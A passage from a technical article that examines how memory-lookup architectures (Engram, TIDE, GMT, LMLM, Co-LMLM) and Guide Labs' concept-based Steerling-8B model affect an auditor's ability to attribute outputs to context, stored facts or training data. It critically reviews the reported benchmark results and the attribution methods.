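They then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram version has a table of 5.7 billion parameters and 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72.

| Test | MoE | Engram | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about named entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
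| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

The two tests closest to pure recall improved least, which is surprising for a module designed to look up knowledge. Cheng and colleagues argue that the lookup frees the early layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the MoE model. If they are right, much of Engram's benefit comes from the extra computation that the lookup makes possible in later layers, which an auditor can't read from the table.

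The lookup is efficient because row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory, outside the graphics processor, slowed generation by at most 2.8%. *NGM* (2026) notes that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combines hashed lookup with a gate that responds to context.

### Switching Engram off

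Cheng and colleagues also ran the trained model with the lookup's output suppressed and everything else unchanged. It kept 29% to 44% of its normal score on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest, and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of parametric knowledge, though they caution that the model always had the lookup during training.

With Engram removed, the Engram model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15. The MoE model, which never had a lookup, scores 48.8. Removing Engram from a finished model therefore lowers the score by about 36 points, but including it from the start raises the score by only 1.9. The 36-point drop reflects how much this model came to depend on the table, and is weak evidence of what a model needs a table for.

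The drop doesn't prove that the missing facts were in the table either. If Engram helps the model recognize that "Princess of Wales" means Diana, and the experts store the facts about her, switching Engram off would block access to those facts without deleting them. The researchers' explanation of the reasoning gains makes this plausible.

Switching Engram off approximates the context-alone run in the four-condition table. It does so more closely than an ordinary transformer allows, because it removes much of the model's recall but, judging by the high reading scores, leaves most of its reading ability. The model can still answer some factual questions from its other weights, so if it names Berlin with a document present and Engram off, the answer may not have come from the document.

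### Two other ways to expose the FFN's role

MemoryLLM turns the FFN itself into a table. In May 2026, much of the same Apple group took a less drastic approach. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, keep the ordinary FFN and add several token tables beside it. At each layer, a router reads the running vector and mixes the tables' vectors for the current token with a "null" option that adds nothing:

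$$x_{\ell+1} = \tilde x_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\tilde x_\ell) + \sum_k \alpha_{\ell,k}\,M_k(t)$$

where $\tilde x_\ell$ is the running vector after attention, $M_k(t)$ is the entry for the token in table $k$, and normalization is left out.

TIDE is meant to help with rare tokens, whose embeddings get little training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, eight tables reduced the loss by 9.0% for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 2.4% for the most common. With 24 tables, the average score on eight tests rose from 61.4% to 63.7%, although the tables also made the model larger. A token's entries are the same in every context, but the router sets how much of each entry to add based on the context. Jaiswal and colleagues' description of a token's memory contribution as independent of context is therefore true only of the entries. TIDE also leaves the ordinary FFN in place, so an auditor can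 read the added tables but still can't read the memory in the FFN.

Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026), in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, replace the FFN with movement between landmarks. Each layer has 128 learned vectors, called centroids. The model describes the current running vector as a mixture of centroids, $c_{\text{source}}$, chooses a target mixture, $c_{\text{target}}$, and adds the normalized difference between them:

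$$\sigma(g)\,\mathrm{LN}(c_{\text{target}} - c_{\text{source}})$$

An analyst can record both mixtures, the learned connections between centroids, and the layer's gate $g$. The lookup depends on context, because the running vector determines the source and helps determine the target. The labels can also be uninformative. In the last layer, 95% to 96% of the tokens in three sample texts moved to the same target centroid.

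GMT had a perplexity of 36.6, compared with 26.9 for a standard transformer. GMT had 82 million parameters and the standard transformer had 103 million, so the difference in size may explain part of the gap. GMT's centroids keep changing while the model runs, so an auditor who wanted to reproduce an answer would need a copy of the memory from when the model gave that answer.

### One token traced through the memory

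Suppose a RAG system retrieves a passage about "the Princess of Wales" in 1985 that never gives her name, and a user asks who she is. Anyone with the weights and the text can calculate which rows an Engram model will read at the word "Wales" before the model runs. The rows' contents are fixed. After the model runs, the gate values and the exact vector that the module added are also available.

The convolution makes that vector harder to divide among phrases, because it mixes entries from up to nine tokens earlier and passes them through a nonlinear function. Removing the convolution hardly affected the loss in a smaller model, so a version for auditors could probably leave it out. A more serious obstacle is that the result passes on to later layers. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) points out that errors in the retrieved rows can spread through those layers to the final prediction. Useful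 information spreads in the same way. For example, a head may carry something about Diana from "Wales" to the end of the prompt, or an expert may use it to recall her name.

Deleting the passage would also remove every lookup its words triggered. If the model then failed to answer "Diana", an ablation test would attribute the answer to the passage, although the name came from training. This is another case where both sources are necessary, and it also applies to MemoryLLM and TIDE.

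| Design | What selects the entry | What sets its strength | Where other learned knowledge can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM | Current token | Fixed for each token | Embeddings and attention |
| Flex-MemoryLLM | Current token | Fixed for each token | Embeddings, attention and the module that reads context |
| TIDE | Current token | Router that reads context | Embeddings, attention and ordinary FFNs |
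| Engram | Last two and three tokens | Gate that reads context | Embeddings, attention and experts |
| Graph Memory Transformer | Running vector | Running vector and a learned gate | Embeddings and attention |

After a small design change, the text alone may no longer determine which memory entries a model reads. *Lngram* (2026), for example, computes an entry's address from the model's running vector.

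MemoryLLM's developers built it around a context-free memory to make FFNs interpretable, whereas Engram's developers wanted a better model for the same size and computation. Engram's row numbers should help an auditor, but this is an inference from how it works, and its developers have no reason to preserve the features an auditor would want. For example, some phrases share a row, so changing the entry for one may also change another. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a follow-up, Engram-Nine, which gave the most common phrases their own rows without improving loss, so a developer could reasonably conclude that these collisions don't matter.

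*EngramEdit* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the shared tables unchanged. It stores each edit as a separate vector under the exact phrase and adds that vector whenever the phrase occurs. An auditor could use the same mechanism to change what the model retrieves for "Princess of Wales" and check whether its answers about Diana change while other answers stay the same.

The test would need more than one wording of each fact, because a fact tied to one phrase may survive in the rest of the model under another phrase. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) gives a model with this kind of memory a fact quiz that includes suitable prompts, such as the Polish for "The capital of France is" and "The main city of France is".

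## Facts moved from the weights to a database

Engram's lookup tables don't stop the model's other weights from learning the same facts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) address this problem by putting facts in a database and adjusting the training loss so that the model gains little from memorizing them. These Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs) are ordinary transformers whose architecture doesn't guarantee the separation, so it depends on how well the training worked.

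### One sentence through annotation, training and generation

LMLMs treat a fact as an entity, a relation and a value. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the entity is Napoleon, the relation is his birth date, and the value is August 15, 1769. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark such facts in a small set of documents and discarded the tenth of its annotations that fitted the preceding text worst. They used the rest to train an annotator with 8 billion parameters, which then processed about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. It turned the Napoleon sentence into:

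> Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The part in brackets is a lookup. The annotator's lookups also supplied the contents of the database, which holds 54.6 million facts.

The LMLM then trains on the annotated text with the usual loss and one change:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The factor $m_t$ is 0 for the value inside a lookup and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for every other token.

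| Part of the annotated sentence | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Predicting ordinary text |
| Opening marker, "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Starting a lookup and writing the query |
| "August 15, 1769" inside the lookup | Nothing |
| "August 15, 1769" after the lookup | Repeating the date |

The second copy of the date still counts towards the loss. The model can predict that copy most easily by repeating the value already in the context, so it learns to use what a lookup returns. It could still memorize the date too, particularly early in training, before it can copy reliably.

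After writing "Napoleon was born on", the trained model opens a lookup and writes "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". Software outside the model compares this query with the database entries and inserts the value of the closest match. If no entry is similar enough, it inserts "unknown", according to *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper. The model then continues writing with the inserted value in its context, like a retrieved document.

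### The contrast with retrieval-augmented generation

An ordinary RAG system gives the model a document to draw on, but any fact already in the weights, such as the one in the Berlin case, stays there. LMLM training is meant to keep the model from storing such facts in its weights.

For their RAG baseline, Zhao and colleagues placed four Wikipedia passages in front of the prompt, and the model had to find the relevant information in them. An LMLM lookup instead inserts one short value at the point in the text where it is used, which makes it easier to connect the value to a particular claim.

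### Perplexity and factual accuracy

Zhao and colleagues trained LMLMs with 124 to 382 million parameters and compared them with standard models trained on the same text without lookups. At the largest size, the standard model had a perplexity of 7.7. The LMLM scored 6.3 when it wrote its own queries and used whatever the database returned, but this test started each lookup at a position the annotator had chosen, which gave the model a cue that a fact came next. A second measure, which also scores the model's predictions of the lookups but supplies the correct values, gave 6.1. Neither measure includes both errors in predicting lookups and the effect of wrong values, so the real gain may be smaller.

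The accuracy tests cover writing biographies (FactScore, which measures the share of generated statements that a reference source supports), completing factual statements (T-REx) and answering questions about little-known entities (PopQA).

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
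| OpenAI's GPT-2 with RAG, 355 million | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LMLM with the GPT-2 design, 355 million | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

The larger LMLM comes close to a model 18 times its size on two tests and far exceeds it on the third. But according to the earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues forced a lookup at the blank in every T-REx statement and raised the logits of the lookup markers when the model wrote biographies. The scores therefore don't measure how often the model would have used the database without this help.

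RAG did much better on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's statements, which come word for word from Wikipedia. Their RAG baseline also used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had different training data from the LMLM, so the two differ in more than retrieval.

The 382-million-parameter LMLM showed no loss of general language ability, averaging 37.8% compared with 37.7% for the standard model. But guessing would score 30.7%, so a loss would be hard to detect with this test.

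### Deleting a fact from the database

To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on these questions with the masked loss and put the answers in the database. They then deleted the entries for 5% of the questions. If the deletion works, the model should behave like one that was never trained on those facts.

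The two models were not significantly different (p > 0.05), and performance on other questions did not fall. The main alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), trains the model further to avoid the unwanted answers. It lowered performance on questions the model was supposed to keep answering.

The experiment shows that masked fine-tuning can keep new, invented facts out of the weights, but not that deletion works for LMLMs in general, because Llama 3.2 had already gone through ordinary pre-training. Facts from Wikipedia are harder to keep out because they recur in many forms. For TOFU, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate the whole dataset and assumed that the database covered all of it, so the results don't reflect the usual annotator's errors. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the statistical test detected no difference, and it could have missed a small amount of remaining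 knowledge.

To delete a real fact, an operator also has to find every copy of it. The database of 54.6 million facts contains 8.5 million relation names, so the same birth date could be stored under "Birth Date", "Born" and "Date of Birth". The software accepts approximate matches, so after the operator deletes one entry, a lookup may return another with the same value. It may also return a related but wrong value, such as the date of Napoleon's death when the query was for his birth date, instead of "unknown".

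Changing an entry should work much like deleting one, but the main experiments did not test editing. Changing Napoleon's birth date would not update a separate entry for his age at his coronation, so the model could write a biography that contradicts itself.

### Co-LMLM and queries without words

The relational format limits the database to facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a July follow-up from much of the same group, removes this restriction by replacing the written query with a vector. When the model produces a marker for a fact, the software takes the model's last-layer vector at that position and searches for the nearest stored key. Each key is a vector that the model computed at a fact in the training text, and the value stored with it is the wording of that fact in the source document.

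The index has no fixed schema, so a value can be any phrase, such as "25 medals in total". It holds about 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone, compared with 145 million for a relational LMLM that the group rebuilt.

To teach the model to produce useful queries, Feldman and colleagues paired every marked fact with a written question. Let $f_i$ be the model's vector at fact $i$ and $q_i$ its vector for the matching question. For a batch of facts, training adds the loss

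$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i \cdot q_k/\tau)}$$

and a second term with the roles of $f$ and $q$ exchanged. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones. This pulls each fact's vector towards its own question and away from the others, so two passages that need the same fact should produce similar queries even if their wording differs. The training questions play no part at run time.

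On Simple English Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 14.0 for a standard model with 360 million parameters to 10.5 for Co-LMLM. The order stayed the same when Feldman and colleagues also counted the cost of predicting where each lookup starts. Accuracy improved on most tests:

| 360 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
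| Standard | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Relational LMLM, rebuilt | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |

The advantage over the relational method is less certain than it appears in the table. Feldman and colleagues describe their rebuilt version as stronger than the original, but it scored 26.6 on PopQA, while the original 382-million-parameter model scored 50.8 on questions from the same subset. The rebuilt version also scored lower on T-REx and FactScore. Differences in the tests, including the earlier help with lookups, may explain this, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement comes from the new queries.

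A version of Co-LMLM trained on a larger collection of web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, which Feldman and colleagues report is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a public leaderboard. SimpleQA is meant to measure the knowledge in a model's weights, but Co-LMLM could look up facts in a database.

### What an auditor can still read

A relational log contains both the query and the value. Co-LMLM keeps the value readable and adds a link to the source document, but its query is a vector instead of text. In one test, the question was who directed *The Photo*, and the lookup returned "Philip Tannura, A.S.C.", a cinematographer. A written query would help an auditor determine whether the model had searched for the wrong attribute or the search had returned a poor match, which is hard to tell from a vector and a wrong name.

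Feldman and colleagues trained LMLM-Asker, a version that writes a full question before every lookup, to measure how readable queries would affect accuracy and speed. It scored 43.2 on PopQA and 15.4 on TriviaQA, while the matching Co-LMLM scored 50.6 and 36.9. LMLM-Asker took 28.6 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 2.2 for Co-LMLM. It also used a separate model to turn its questions into vectors, so part of the gap in accuracy may come from a weaker search.

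Storing the training questions with their vectors might partly remedy this. Because training places each query near its matching question, an auditor could search for the questions closest to an unreadable query. Those questions would be an approximate translation of the query, and someone would have to test how often it is right.

### Facts that remain in the weights

The simplest test for remaining knowledge is to switch off the database. Both groups ran it and emphasized how far the scores fell. The standard model is a more useful comparison, because it shows how much a model of the same size learns when nothing discourages memorization. On T-REx, the results were:

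| Model | Standard model | Database off | Database on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382 million | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, Wikipedia | 46.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web text | 50.5 | 33.3 | 54.5 |

Without its database, the LMLM keeps 74% of the standard model's score, and the Co-LMLMs keep 59% and 66%. Some of these answers are easy to guess from the statement, so the percentages don't measure stored facts directly. Even so, they don't support the earlier paper's claim that an LMLM "does not memorize factual answers". In the final version, Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains.

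They also found that the loss on values inside lookups stayed high during training on TOFU, and took this as a sign that the model had not stored the values. This is weak evidence because training never optimizes the model's predictions at those positions, so the loss there could stay high even if the model could state the fact elsewhere.

Some of the knowledge that remains in the weights comes from facts the annotator missed, because the model trains on these in the ordinary way. Feldman and colleagues checked the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles, using Claude Opus 5 to label the facts and reviewing several articles themselves. Their annotator had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If that rate held for all of Wikipedia, the model would have trained on several million unmarked facts. Asking the model about the missed facts with the database off would be a more direct test, but Feldman and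 colleagues did not report one.

The count also leaves out facts that the annotator skipped on purpose. The instructions for the first annotations exclude common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A Co-LMLM would therefore probably learn by design in its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and deleting a database entry would not remove that fact.

The model may also infer a deleted fact from other facts. A text that gives the year of Napoleon's death and his age at the time nearly determines his year of birth. Even the training questions can reveal facts. One question, about the position Arun Kumar Sharma held before becoming a reader (a university rank), revealed that promotion before the article mentioned it. About 2% of the annotations that Feldman and colleagues checked had a leak of this kind.

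An experimenter could test for inference by deleting one fact, leaving in place the facts that imply it, and asking the model for the deleted fact with the database on. To rule out guessing, the experimenter would need to compare the result with that of a model trained without any of those facts. Neither the TOFU tests, which deleted groups of entries, nor the other main experiments examined this case.

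Switching off the database also comes close to running the model on context alone, which an ordinary transformer doesn't support. On TriviaQA, the web-text Co-LMLM scored 9.2% with neither the database nor retrieved passages, 36.9% with only the database, and 48.8% with both. Feldman and colleagues did not report a score with passages but no database, which would measure how well the model reads when it has lost much of its factual recall.

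### Wrong lookups and missing ones

The model can fail to start a lookup, or the lookup can return the wrong value. Comparing the log with the correct answers reveals both errors. Feldman and colleagues made this comparison for 100 PopQA questions. The web-text model answered 55 correctly. Of the 45 errors, 32 followed a lookup that did not return the answer. In 12 cases, the model never searched for the right fact, and in one it had the answer but did not state it.

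Some wrong lookups come from ambiguous questions. Asked who wrote *Rage*, the software returned Bob Woodward, but the test expected Jonathan Kellerman, and at least five books have that title. A log makes such errors easy to trace because it records both the wrong name and its source.

A missing lookup is harder to notice because the weights can supply the answer without leaving an entry in the log. The weights can also supply the answer after a fact is deleted from the database. In the Co-LMLM tests, the model continued without a retrieved value whenever no stored key was similar enough, so it could still answer from its weights. An operator who wants the model to decline instead would have to add that behaviour.

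Feldman and colleagues also tested forced lookups, in which the software starts a search before every answer. This raised PopQA accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%. It corrected 101 answers but introduced errors in 63 that had been right.

### Why a lookup log does not prove the source

The model can ignore a retrieved value or use it for something other than the words that immediately follow. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura from Zhao and colleagues, a lookup for the club he joined returned "Kawasaki Frontale". The model then wrote the date July 30, 2015, and named the club later in the sentence. Someone checking the log would find an unrelated lookup right before the date.

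Anyone who compares the log with the text can see a mismatch like this. A match is harder to interpret. If a lookup returns August 15, 1769, and the model writes the same date, the log proves that the value entered the context, but the model may still have produced the date from its weights. The same uncertainty arises with a document in RAG. The error count by Feldman and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because a model that ignores a correct value and recalls the same fact still gives a correct answer.

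An auditor could find out by running the prompt twice more, once with a false value in the lookup and once with lookups blocked. This is easy to arrange because the software outside the model controls what goes into the text. Suppose the original answer is 1769 and the false value is 1770:

| Answer with the false value | Answer with lookups blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | Wrong or missing | The answer depends on the lookup |
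| 1770 | 1769 | The model follows the lookup but can also recall the fact |
| 1769 | 1769 | The model ignores the lookup and recalls the fact |

In the second case, the log correctly identifies what determined the answer, but deleting the database entry would not make the model forget the date. Both groups blocked lookups, but they reported scores for whole datasets, which don't show what happened to individual answers. Neither project's main experiments included a false value.

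## Steerling-8B and its additive output layer

A lookup log covers only the facts a model retrieves, not the rest of its computation. Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, wanted a model whose every token could be explained, and in February 2026 it released one with 8 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs claims that the model can trace any output to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to the training data. Six months later, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues described the design and reported tests of it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

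Steerling-8B is about seven times the size of the largest MemoryLLM and hundreds of times the size of the Late Fusion models, whose developers also wanted them to be interpretable. Guide Labs published the weights, so outsiders can run the model, and a developer describes doing so in Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*. But all the Steerling-8B test results below come from Guide Labs itself.

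### Writing by filling in masks

Steerling-8B is trained with masked diffusion instead of next-token prediction. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the text's tokens, and the model learns to restore the originals. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and repeatedly fills in the position it is most confident about. When the block is complete, it moves on to the next one. Each position can attend to its whole block and to all earlier blocks.

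The mask is the useful part for attribution. Masks appeared throughout training, so the model has learned to treat one as a position about which nothing is known.

### Splitting the final vector into concepts

The output layer builds on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. Such a model first scores an input on concepts that people have named, then predicts from those scores alone. A bird classifier, for example, could score wing colour and beak shape and use only these scores to choose a species. No list of concepts covers everything in a text, so in 2024 Ismail and colleagues added a second set of unlabelled concepts for models that generate content. Steerling-8B has both sets, plus a residual for whatever they miss.

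At each position, the transformer produces a final vector $h$. A small network reads $h$ and gives each known concept $i$ an activation $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and another does the same for each unknown concept $j$, with activation $b_j$. Every concept also has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $D_j$. The model then rebuilds $h$ as a sum:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i a_i K_i}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\sum_j b_j D_j}_{\text{unknown}} + \varepsilon$$

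The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$ after subtracting the other two parts. Since the output layer only multiplies by the unembedding matrix, the logit of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\text{logit}_y = \sum_i a_i\,(K_i \cdot U_y) + \sum_j b_j\,(D_j \cdot U_y) + \varepsilon \cdot U_y$$

Direct logit attribution divides a logit by component, whereas this equation divides it by topic.

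Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts, with names such as "Genetic alteration methodologies", and 101,196 unknown ones. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position. The unknown concepts have no names, but Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that researchers can list the tokens whose logits each one raises most.

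### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose vectors have two numbers each and the final vector is $h = (3, 2)$. The known concepts, mainly "German cities", supply $(2, 0.5)$, and the unknown concepts supply $(0.5, 2)$. The residual is therefore $(0.5, -0.5)$. If the output vectors are $(2, 1)$ for "Berlin" and $(2, -1)$ for "Bonn", the logits are:

| Part | "Berlin" | "Bonn" | Difference |
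|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Unknown concepts | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Logit | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The known concepts contribute the most to the logit for "Berlin", but "German cities" raises the logits for both city names almost equally, and a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logit for "Berlin" would still be 3 higher than the other city's without the known concepts, while the two would tie at 5 without the unknown concepts. The largest contribution to a token's logit therefore may not explain why the model chose that token over another, so an analyst should also compare the contributions to a plausible alternative.

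### How much the exact split guarantees

Because the residual is whatever the other two parts leave out, the three parts always add up to the original $h$, as Madsen and colleagues state in an appendix. Deleting the concept module from the finished model would therefore leave all its outputs unchanged in ordinary use. An analyst could make the same kind of exact split in any transformer with a linear output layer by choosing any set of vectors, even random ones, and calling the rest a residual.

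The residual lets a prediction bypass the concepts, so Guide Labs' earlier claim in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" is too strong. For an edit to a concept to change the output, the software has to keep the residual fixed. If it recalculated the residual after the edit, the new residual would cancel the change.

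Training makes the concept parts large by randomly dropping some of the residual, which encourages the model to predict from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share by adding the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts and dividing by the total for all three parts. For "Berlin" in the example above, that gives 7.5 out of 8, or 94%. For Steerling-8B, the average is 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% in the version trained to follow instructions, with the residual making up the rest.

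These figures combine named and unnamed concepts. The unnamed part learns to reproduce whatever the labels leave out, so the total can be high even if named concepts contribute little. The measure also counts contributions that raise the scores of several candidate tokens equally.

Removing the residual is a better test because the prediction then depends on the concepts alone. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the researchers trained a smaller model without any residual from the start, its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the normal version. The residual may help a model learn even if the finished model depends little on it, although the difference in size could also explain why the results differ.

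### Where the concept labels come from

To train the known concepts, Guide Labs needed labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. It had a language model attach short tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, and had the language model name the remaining groups. They then trained a smaller model to label 11 billion passages with the resulting concepts.

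The labels are noisy. On passages outside the annotator's training set, a language model rated the predicted concepts' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means moderately present. The labels also apply to whole passages, typically around 150 tokens long, so they don't show which words express a concept. The training loss only requires the model to detect each labelled concept somewhere in the passage.

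In a blind test, annotators saw the words most strongly associated with each of 34 concepts and rated how well different names fitted them. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.08 to 2.72 for names of similar concepts. The test evaluated the names as summaries of word lists, so it does not establish that the corresponding vectors inside Steerling-8B have the same meaning.

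### Attribution to the prompt

To score a prompt token, Madsen and colleagues ask how much the output logit would change if a mask replaced it. They estimate this with integrated gradients, a method that moves the token's embedding $e_i$ in small steps away from the mask's embedding $e_{\text{mask}}$ and adds up the effect on the logit:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\,(e_i - e_{\text{mask}})\cdot\nabla\,\text{logit}_y\!\left(e_{\text{mask}} + \tfrac{s}{S}(e_i - e_{\text{mask}})\right)$$

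Here $S$ is the number of steps and $\nabla$ is the slope of the logit at each step. Other versions of the method start from a vector of zeros or a padding token, which most models never learned to treat as missing information. Steerling-8B has a better starting point, and its developers continued to mask prompt tokens during instruction training to preserve it.

The model was trained only on the two ends of the path, although they also say that it was trained on the states along it. It never received a vector halfway between the mask and "Germany" in training. An auditor can avoid this problem by masking the token outright and running the model again, which takes one run per token. As with any removal test, a low score wouldn't prove that the model had ignored the document.

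### Attribution to training data

The third kind of attribution searches for training passages that resemble the output. The system averages Steerling-8B's final vectors over a passage the model has written, and a small network converts the average into the format of a separate embedding model, which has already turned all 11 billion training passages into vectors. The system returns the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the converted average, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

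This establishes resemblance, not causal influence, and Madsen and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Measuring influence would require estimating how the output would change if a passage had been missing from training, which they consider intractable at this scale. The method also doesn't fully meet their own standard for resemblance, because they say similarity scores should reflect the model's own representation of the text, but the stored vectors come from the other model.

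The company's earlier posts made stronger claims. The February announcement said that the training data "drove" the output. In March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described tracing outputs to documents that had shaped them, although it ranked those documents by similarity. One of its examples pairs the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" with passages about Abraham Lincoln. The texts are similar, but the model is unlikely to have learned that Obama was the 44th president from a passage about Lincoln.

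The paper reports that searches for passages taken from the index returned the original among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed index works well as a search tool, but it is not evidence that the passages it finds influenced the model.

### Why the scores can't weigh context against memory

| Attribution | What the score measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | Effect of a token compared with a mask | Logits |
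| Concepts | A topic's part of the final sum | Logits |
| Training data | Resemblance between passages | Cosine similarity |

The scores for prompt tokens and concepts have the same unit, but they divide the same logit in different ways. If the word "Germany" in the question scores 3 and the concept "German cities" scores 4.5, adding them would count some influence twice, because the word helps activate the concept.

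Neither list has an entry for parametric memory. Prompt attribution assigns all credit to the input, as Unpack does. The concept scores can't show whether the model used parametric memory, because "German cities" could be active whether "Berlin" came from a document or from memory. A similarity score can't be converted into a share of a logit, and a close match would be likely in either case because the training data contains many passages about Berlin.

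Switching off a concept also doesn't provide the missing context-alone run. The known concepts are mostly topics, but the auditor needs to remove a single fact. Suppressing "German cities" could make the model worse at writing about Berlin even when the context contains the answer.

### The cost in size and performance

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. That share shrinks as models grow because the number of concepts stays fixed. In the smallest models of the company's scaling study, with 10 million parameters in the main network, the module made up 89% of the total.

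The scaling study trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models of several sizes, with and without the module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as compute grows. They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the training runs used $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations without the module and $10^{19}$ to about $3\times10^{20}$ with it, so the two groups overlap over only a factor of ten. The three orders of magnitude seem to include Steerling-8B itself, which used $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations and has no counterpart without the module.

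The smaller models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so perplexity was about 12% higher than forecast. This supports the claim that such models scale predictably, but it can't show how much the module hurt performance at 8 billion parameters.

Comparisons with other companies' models are less direct still:

| Version of Steerling-8B | Average score | Average of similar-sized models | Relative shortfall |
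|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 (six models) | 11% |
| Instruction-trained, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 (five models) | 26% |

The first row matches the company's claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of peers that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It beats the older Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B but trails OLMo 2 by nearly 16 points. The instruction-trained version is much further behind.

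The concept module may not be responsible for these gaps. The developers found that they had masked too much text late in pretraining, which lowered scores on MMLU, and that the training data contained little mathematics or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired some of the damage. To measure how much the module affects performance at this size, they would need to train the same model on the same data without it.

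### Steering with concepts

Users can steer Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the running vector at masked positions, in a chosen layer and every layer after it. To test this, the researchers picked 72 concepts at random and had a language model give each output two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either rating is low.

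| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained model, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained model, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts did not activate however strongly the researchers added their vectors, so they included some steering in the next stage of training. One added loss rewarded the model for activating the concept when steered, and another rewarded it for using words associated with that concept. Steering improved as a result, but it still scored no higher overall than prompting the earlier model.

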